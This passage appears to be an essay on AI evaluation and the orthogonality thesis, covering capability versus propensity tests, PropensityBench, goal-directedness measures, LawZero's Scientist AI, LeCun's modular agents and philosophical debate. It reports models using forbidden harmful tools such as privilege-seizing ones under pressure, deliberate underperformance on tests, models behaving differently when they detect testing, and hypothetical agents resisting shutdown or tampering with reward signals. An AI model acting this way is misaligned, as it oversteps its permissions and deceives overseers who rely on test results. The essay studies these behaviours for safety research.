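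Ability and tendency need separate tests because a harmful act requires both. The chance that a model breaks into a system on a given job is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose one model tries on 1% of jobs and succeeds in half of its attempts, while another tries on half of its jobs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Both break in on one job in 200, but they need different remedies. The developer of the more skilled model might train it further to stop it from trying, and guard it closely against theft. The developer of the less skilled model should worry mostly about the next version, which may try just as often and succeed much more often.

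The tendency to cause harm can also come from the person using the model. A model that can break into computer systems but never does so on its own is still dangerous if it will do so for any criminal who asks, so Shevlane and colleagues count resisting malicious users as part of alignment. They advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". A developer who wants to release such a model needs strong controls on its use and strong evidence that it will behave as intended.

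*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) brought the distinction into European policy. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting, had co-written the 2023 paper. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories promise tests that assess "the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). (Affordances are what a model's surroundings let it do, for instance through the tools it can use.) Because of the "and/or", this wording does not by itself require a propensity test for every risk.

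Elsewhere the Code puts capability first. Signatories must define tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities", and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". They don't have to give a model the Code's cybersecurity protections if its capabilities are inferior to those of some model that anyone can download, however badly it tends to behave. That is reasonable as a rule about theft, because thieves will use a stolen model for their own purposes. Signatories must also usually give some outside evaluators a model's most capable version on the market and a matching version with the fewest safety measures. Tests of the second version come closer to showing what the model can do when its training doesn't make it refuse.

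The official use of "propensity" covers more than the will. The examples that BCLP, a law firm, lists from the Code's appendix include "lack of performance reliability" as well as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make up facts. A model that invents a citation may be unable to produce the right one, or it may have a habit of answering when it should admit ignorance. An evaluator has to test the model's knowledge to find out which.

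The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses looser wording. In a passage quoted by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the report recommends "capability evaluations to assess potentially dangerous behaviours". A capability evaluation can show that a model could behave dangerously, but not how often it would.

### A capability test and a propensity test

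*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple capability test in a simulated world of blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times before stating its height, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2. Everitt and colleagues ran the test 30 times per model with three, four and five blocks, and recorded the errors. This test is harmless, but testers could find out whether a model can write malware in the same way, by setting the task and scoring the result.

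In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model's skill from affecting its score. They gave each model a job and two tools for finishing it, one safe and one harmful. For example, a harmful tool might seize higher access rights to read some logs. The instructions explained that both tools would do the job, but named the harmful one and warned against using it. The harmful tool needed no inputs, so any model that could call a tool could use it. The tools were simulated, so nothing dangerous happened when a model used the harmful one.

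The safe tool always returned an error, with a message blaming the system behind it and not the model's request. If the model didn't turn to the harmful tool, it received up to twelve messages of rising urgency, about deadlines, financial losses or its own replacement, for instance. With 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, there were 5,874 tasks. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the model called the harmful tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, of which these are six:

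| Model | No pressure | Rising pressure | Rising pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

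These models are no longer current, but their results still illustrate that a propensity is hard to sum up in one number because it depends on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, look alike without pressure but very different under it.

The design also limits what the score can show. The two tools are supposed to be equivalent, but the safe one never works, so the model in effect chooses between breaking a rule and failing at its job. The score is useful evidence of how the model makes that choice, but it doesn't show that the model would pick the harmful tool if the safe one worked.

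The test also doesn't fully remove the influence of understanding on the results. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled, although the tools and the warnings stayed the same. They infer that models were reacting to alarming words instead of reasoning about consequences. If so, part of what looks like a bad tendency is poor reasoning.

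When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered no over 99 per cent of the time. Their use of these tools under pressure therefore resembles the cases in the medieval dispute about acting against one's own judgement. A voluntarist could say that the models kept their judgement and acted against it. An intellectualist could say that the judgement itself may have changed under pressure, since the reasons models wrote down when they used a harmful tool sometimes included an argument that the benefits outweighed the risks. The written reasons can't settle this, since they may not be what produced the choice.

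Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' general ability, as ranked on the LMArena leaderboard, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that capability and propensity are largely decoupled. Twelve models are too few to establish that, because the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. A model with too little caution may delete the wrong files, and one with too much may refuse to delete any. Standard statistical models of test scores assume that more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces a formula for propensities in which success is likely only when the propensity falls within an "ideal band". In experiments with six families of language models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour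 on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which cites the EU Code as a reason for such work, reports that which propensities matter depends on the task. A tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know mattered on benchmarks where half the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage. A score on what looks like a pure test of ability can therefore depend partly on what the model tends to do.

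### Ability as success when trying

If tendencies affect test scores, a low score doesn't prove a lack of ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the distinction between competence and performance, which they trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the knowledge that lets a speaker form and understand sentences, while performance is what she actually says, including the slips. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in bad light without having lost the ability. Likewise, a better-worded prompt can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

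The distinction between competence and performance is not quite the same as the one between capability and propensity. A speaker may fall silent because she is exhausted or because she would rather not talk, and in both cases her performance falls short of her competence. Propensity is only one possible cause of that gap, along with others such as poor light and bad prompts.

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model may do a task reliably under some conditions and still not be able to do it, because it might succeed by coincidence. Kevin might identify forged vases because he has memorised which ones they are, or because he picks the most worn vases and those happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can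 add.

BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers found that three simple rules of thumb largely explained its scores, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples they built to defeat those rules.

Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis of ability: a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. To test for this, they suggest checking that the output changes when the problem changes, say from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and stays the same when only the wording changes. An evaluator would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that fail this test, and count the successes among the rest.

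On this account, measuring ability already requires some notion of trying. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty when they had to exclude agents that deliberately performed badly. Harding and Sharadin remark that philosophers of action often analyse trying in terms of the agent's will, and that their own version is less demanding. It requires only a pattern in the model's outputs and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

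Such a thin notion of trying doesn't handle deliberate failure well. Suppose a model always answers addition problems with the correct sum plus one. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so by the behavioural test it is trying to add. Since it never succeeds, the evaluator would conclude that it can't add. But the simplest way to be wrong by exactly one every time is to work out the right answer first, which suggests that the model can add. The bribed chess player poses the same problem, because she responds to everything on the board that an honest player would.

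Harding and Sharadin can reply that their definition depends on the *best* explanation, and that "adding one to the sum" explains these answers better than "adding". They offer the behavioural test as only one way to apply the definition, and accept that some cases may require looking inside the model. This reply is adequate for an error this regular. A player who deliberately loses one game in ten and varies her blunders would be much harder to catch, and there is a proof that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions.

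### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt and colleagues measured ability in order to find out something else: how fully a model uses what it can do towards a goal that someone has given it. They call this goal-directedness, and compute it from three average results on the same task:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

The random result is what the model would get by choosing its actions at random. The full-use result is what it would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses all the relevant abilities it has.

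Nobody can observe the full-use result, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from tests of the separate skills. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, using the same unreliable measurements as in the height test. They simulate full use as follows:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from an actual run.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the model made in the height test.
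3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model with this much skill at measuring should average 17. If its actual towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2 divided by 2, or 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and, given the margin of error, may have used theirs fully. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements,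 and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

The goal-directedness scores don't simply measure success at the task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was all they had to do. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, so they got lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement its performance stayed well below the full-use estimate.

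The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, although every task involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the simulator's replies, and the eight models they tested are now old.

The shortfall may not be a matter of will. Applying a skill in the middle of a longer job may itself be a further skill. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right general plan, and the longer text didn't explain the drop either. The models may also have a competing goal. Developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, and a model that favours brevity will measure less. The formula covers only the goal in the instructions, so it can't distinguish weak motivation from motivation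 towards something else.

A high score is similarly ambiguous, since a model might pursue the given goal only as a means to another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as models grow more capable, because behaving well may be useful to a system with bad goals.

The formula also depends on the model trying in the short tests of skill. Everitt and colleagues assume that these tests need less goal-directedness than the longer tasks, which is plausible for tasks with blocks. But a model may score below its real ability, and according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. If the model in the example did badly enough on the height test to lower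 its full-use estimate from 17 centimetres to 16.2, its goal-directedness would rise from 0.6 to a perfect 1, even though it built the same towers.

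## Designs that keep knowledge apart from goals

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model lacks an ability or isn't using it, so some researchers would rather build machines in which knowledge and goals are separate by design. A designer could leave the goals out, put them in a separate component, or train a network and then look for a part that holds its goal.

### A machine that only answers

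In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very limited affordances and no goals. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains a preference if its developers give one category double weight.

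The design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories about a drug fit the data equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter theory gives a 1 per cent chance that the drug harms patients, and the longer one gives 90 per cent. The machine would return 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 19 per cent. Ordinary training might produce a network that relies on the shorter theory alone and gives 1 per cent.

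The world model, which explains, and the inference machine, which judges, both belong to the intellect. The only will involved is that of the person asking. The design can work only if, contrary to Aquinas, a machine can understand what is good without starting to want it.

### Keeping goals out of the training

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make its fullest argument so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the part that gives probabilities the Predictor and propose two rules for training it.

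LawZero would convert most training text into records of who said what, because people write with purposes, and a model that learns to continue their text may also learn to imitate those purposes. For example, a record would state that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor would learn from the record and treat the claim itself as an open question.

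The other rule, consequence invariance, forbids rewarding the Predictor for anything its answers bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do. The player can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A predictor could similarly learn to make its forecasts come true if people acted on them and its developers then rewarded it for accuracy. The Predictor would train on a fixed set of past data, where no answer can improve its score by changing the world. If asked, it could still forecast what people would do with an answer.

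Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that this training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the right probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks' weights are random, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because the training contains no signal about consequences.

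Neither number has been measured. The very accurate Predictors matter most, and nobody has sampled them to see how many are dangerous. If great accuracy about a complicated world usually came with goals, R could be large in this group. Bengio and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about C by checking whether the quantities that guide training also predict which Predictors are dangerous. The design also needs a working method for converting the text, and so far they have specified only what that method must achieve.

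### Choosing what to think about

A machine can't consider every hypothesis, so it has to prioritize some over others, and that looks like a preference. (The closely related frame problem is an old puzzle in AI about how a machine can tell what is relevant.) Aquinas's distinction between exercise and determination fits this objection well. The evidence may determine what the intellect concludes, but something still has to set it to work on one question rather than another.

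In *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues respond by dividing the work again, between a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and directs attention, and a neutral estimator that supplies the probabilities. The design can tolerate a biased generator because the estimator checks its output, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. The system would also have no curiosity. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it would average over them rather than look for an experiment to decide between them.

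A useful system may still need to search databases or run code. Bengio and colleagues would leave these actions to people or to ordinary code that people can inspect. If a learned component chooses the tools, its developers should judge its success only by gains in accuracy, never by its effects on the world.

This reply accepts much of the objection and moves the preferences to places where they should do less harm. Choosing a tool because it will make an answer more accurate is still a preference, but a narrow one. The comparison with proofs is less reassuring, because a checker can reject a bad argument but can't supply one that the generator left out. If the generator never suggests that a drug might damage the liver, the estimator may never take that into account. Bengio and colleagues would have the system withhold answers when it is very uncertain, which helps only if it can tell that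 it may have overlooked something.

A second objection is that a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues conceded this in 2025. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each answer and reports back what happened. Armstrong's oracle argument relied on the same construction.

Their main technical reply is a guardrail, in which the system also estimates the harm an answer would do. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds its prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues would also have the system refuse questions about what agents would do, such as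 how an expert chemist would make LSD.

Refusing those questions would not stop a patient user, who could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to work and choose the best one, without mentioning an agent. Only the guardrail could prevent this, and it relies on the designers' judgement about which outcomes are harmful and how much risk to accept. The 2026 proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

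### Goals in a module of their own

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described an agent made of separate modules (LeCun, 2022). The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts what would follow from possible actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which measures the agent's "level of discomfort" (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). The actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that prepares the other modules for each task.

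In LeCun's design, the world model performs most of the functions of the intellect. The will is divided between the actor, which chooses actions, and the cost module, which holds the goals. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, never changes. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module is a trained neural network except the actor and the intrinsic cost. Training could therefore make the agent more knowledgeable without altering its final goals. But people would have to write an intrinsic cost that still describes what they want when a very capable actor searches for ways to lower it.

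Researchers have since built the predicting and planning parts. Their models predict an embedding of the next scene, a list of numbers that summarises it, rather than every pixel. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes how an earlier model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from over a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data. To give a robot arm a task, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. The program generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to that of the picture. In *RoboJEPA*'s version, the robot carries out only the first action and then plans again.

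Suppose a robot's planner uses embeddings of only two numbers, and the embedding of the goal picture is (3, 1). If the model predicts that pushing a cup leads to (2, 1) and lifting it leads to (0, 1), the distances to the goal are 1 and 3, so the robot pushes. If someone replaces the goal picture with one at (0, 2), the distances become about 2.2 and 1, so the robot lifts. The predictions stay the same, just as a route planner's map does when the destination changes. However, the encoder in such a planner keeps only what affects the next state, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) explains, so a goal that depends on some other detail may be impossible to express.

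Planning with embeddings is much faster than planning with generated pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses embeddings, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives about four minutes for the pixel approach. But V-JEPA 2-AC implements only part of LeCun's design, since a person sets the goal for each task and the system has no built-in intrinsic cost. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue world models at a new company, AMI, which has $1.03 billion in funding. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) also reports that preprints from researchers close to him found current models still brittle.

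Efforts to improve these planners have begun to blur the separation between knowledge and goals. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the earlier results "promising yet still limited". According to *VJEPA* (2026), it shapes the embeddings so that the distance between a state and a goal reflects how good the state is for reaching that goal. This still works for many goals, but it builds information useful for choosing actions into the world model. *LeWAM* (2026) goes further and trains a single model both to predict the next state and to produce actions, so that it can act without planning.

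LeCun's design also needs a way to select what to attend to, and it explicitly uses the goal. In VentureBeat's example, an agent needs something to drive in a nail, so the configurator would set perception to look for heavy, solid objects and would adjust the world model and the cost module as well. If the configurator only selects from what the world model already contains, the same knowledge remains available for other goals. But Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that training signals can pass from one module to those that feed it. If developers trained the modules together, an agent that spent years driving nails might learn a lot about weight and very little about colour. Its goals would then have shaped its knowledge, even though they had their own module.

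### Replacing the target of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth supposes that a trained network contains a general search process, which can take any target and look for ways to reach it. An engineer would locate that process and the network's own concept of something people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, then make that concept the target. The search process and the network's concepts would correspond to the intellect, and the target to the will. If this worked, it would remove the risk that a network has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended.

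Wentworth's idea assumes that trained networks have concepts close enough to people's own for an engineer to find or express the target, and that their search can be given a new target. Experimenters have partly redirected a small maze-solving network by editing its internal representation of the goal, but larger networks may not work the same way. Wentworth adds that people would still have to pick the right target, and he does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

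Commenters on the proposal doubted that the search would be so separate. A network can't examine every plan. If it compares ten and picks the best, most of the work is in generating those ten, and the network may have learned to generate plans that suit its old goal. One commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Those methods would still help the bribed player, who could choose the moves that Stockfish rates worst, but they would be of little use if an engineer gave Stockfish a goal about its number of pawns.

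Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a rough guide to the remaining distance wherever the exit is. He also pointed to a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints at a party and ship books abroad by Christmas. People can evidently apply the same reasoning to very different goals.

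The commenter who raised Stockfish answered that people are much better at pursuing some goals than others, for example better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A retargeted AI might pursue human values clumsily and lose out to rivals that had kept their specialised shortcuts. Another commenter expected less competition and thought developers with such good tools could retarget all the AIs that mattered. Wentworth accepts that changing the target may change a mind in other ways. He thinks most people act mainly out of habit, and that a person rewired to pursue a single target would be "quite different from normal humans".

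## Arguments that greater understanding changes goals

Designers who store knowledge and goals in separate parts assume that a machine can keep learning without acquiring new goals. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis reject this assumption on grounds like Aquinas's, and conclude that a superintelligence would come to want what is truly good. Others conclude only that its goals would change as it learned, not necessarily for the better.

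### Beliefs that bring their own motives

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) breaks the most direct of these arguments, the motivating-belief objection, into steps:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. Accurate moral beliefs motivate the agent that holds them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs rule out some goals.
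4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

If a machine that wanted only paperclips learned that melting down hospitals for their steel is wrong, the belief itself would give it a motive to stop.

The argument depends on three disputed claims. There must be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must move it to act (moral internalism). The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per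 cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which would make the share lower.

Bostrom answers the claim about accurate beliefs by arguing that an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. The blog post calls this odd, since skill at choosing means must include skill at forming accurate beliefs about the world. That is true of beliefs the paperclip maker needs for its work, such as beliefs about steel and about how people will react to losing their hospitals. It needs to know that people think it wrong to melt hospitals down, but not whether they are right, because that doesn't affect the number of paperclips.

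A defender of the objection can answer that a mind able to discover difficult truths of one kind will discover the others too. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will agree about morality if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones. But an agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to find its mistakes in arithmetic, because they will make it run out of wire. It may have no such reason to find its mistakes about morality if they don't affect how many paperclips it makes.

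Bostrom responds to the claim that moral beliefs motivate by suggesting that a strong enough standing desire could override them. The blog post argues that this is doubtful, because a moral belief would supply a decisive reason and so should motivate strongly. This argument confuses how good a reason is with how strongly it motivates someone. A smoker may agree that she has decisive reason to quit and still light another cigarette. *Against Coercion* has a similar difficulty. It predicts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted, but it also holds that praise and blame make sense only because moral agents can break moral rules. If they can, knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that they will follow them.

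Dung thinks even the strongest internalism gives no reassurance about how a superintelligence would act. Strong internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motive to do it. They can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they would deny that she is making real moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and strong internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Weaker internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

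The objection is stronger as a claim about how minds develop. Dung reports a hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a developer could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability. Dung replies that skill in moral reasoning is different from moral motivation, but Railton's word "responsive" could cover both. Under Railton's hypothesis, an immoral superintelligence is possible but unlikely. Experiments could test the hypothesis.

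Bostrom's remaining answer is that a system might be too alien to have beliefs or desires at all. This adds little because it includes the condition that engineers could make such a system pursue any goal they chose, which, as the blog post points out, is the orthogonality thesis itself.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, though during a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone. The case is a useful test of whether skill at planning is enough to remove an absurd preference. Bostrom replied that such a man could still plan impeccably. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* calls this "a dubious definitional game" and suggests that anyone so good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent, because the indifference conflicts with his other desires.

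This argument has some merit. Suppose the man is due to have a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £100 to move it to Tuesday, when the hospital has no anaesthetist, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes he minds very much, and pays another £100 to move it back. He has spent £200 to end up where he started, which a good planner would have foreseen.

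But a good planner could avoid wasting the money in more than one way. He could begin to care in advance about pain on Tuesdays, or he could ask the hospital on Monday to refuse any further changes. The second option suits his Monday preferences better and leaves his indifference as it was. And a man who didn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he was having it would never waste the money. His preference would be as strange as that of Parfit's man, but it would be consistent. Parfit could still object that "Tuesday" is only a label and no reason to ignore pain. Neither he nor Bostrom settles whether a brilliant planner must care about reasons of that sort.

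### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that advocates of work on AI risk have relied on two meanings of "intelligence" without noticing. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to the human species.

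"Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that a superintelligent AI could escape human control, which the paper says would require general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The paper takes this thesis to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. It accepts both premises when they are read charitably, but holds that the conclusion doesn't follow because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

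Müller and Cannon think the argument still fails if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout. If it always means general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If it always means instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. Superhuman chess programs already exist and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a program that could do this wouldn't also ask whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that, on the standard picture, can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but can't think that some things are more important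 than winning at Go.

They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier carrying out orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. This comparison is not enough to make their case, because a general who decides to lose a battle still does so to win the war. She understands the problem more broadly without changing her goal, as Bostrom expects of a paperclip maker. To support their argument, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning. Some generals do ask this, which shows that a general intelligence can question its goals, but not that it must.

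Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, and that the Go program could entertain every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, since a superintelligence can by definition think about whatever people can. But it might not accept those thoughts, because more intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a clever Go player will see that. If "better" means something else, such as "involves fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments", the program can agree that keeping a promise is better without being motivated to keep one.

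Müller and Cannon say that a purely instrumental agent cannot have certain thoughts, including that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. But such an agent has an excellent reason to accept this one, as the example of the man with the operation shows.

Häggström adds that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips should nearly always keep that goal, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder. But a more powerful AI might promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine switched its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach if it refused. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom lists milder cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

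The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. But if every machine that revises its goal must have had a different one all along, no revision can count as evidence against the stability of goals, much as no action could count against Hume once he allowed passions that nobody feels. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" because his answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

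Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound version of the standard argument, and they accept that merely instrumental AI could do great damage. In reply to critics, they conceded that the argument might need only an AI that could escape control, not one that certainly would. They also said they had no theory of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything. Their case needs such a theory, because the ability to question a goal doesn't determine what the agent will replace it with. Defenders of orthogonality who want the thesis to cover general intelligence also have to argue for that, and can't derive it from a definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to a goal.

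### Goals that move without converging

Jessica Taylor, who writes about the theory of AI alignment, argues in her obliqueness thesis that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones. (An oblique line is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another.) She mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. Taylor doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed. She argues that beliefs and values can be exchanged for one another without changing behaviour, and that learning changes the concepts in which an agent's goals are expressed.

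*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine told to keep a room at a set temperature, say 20 degrees. The machine has learned classical physics, so its goal refers to the movement of atoms. Its owners then upgrade it to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its new model of the world may not include atoms at all, and it has to work out what its goal now is. *Ontology identification* describes a similar case, in which a machine is supposed to turn matter into diamond but knows only the physics of 1900.

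A designer could avoid the problem by giving the machine a goal about its own inputs, such as a thermometer reading of 20, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the machine's model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because the machine might get the reading without warming the room, just as AIXI might get its reward without doing the intended task.

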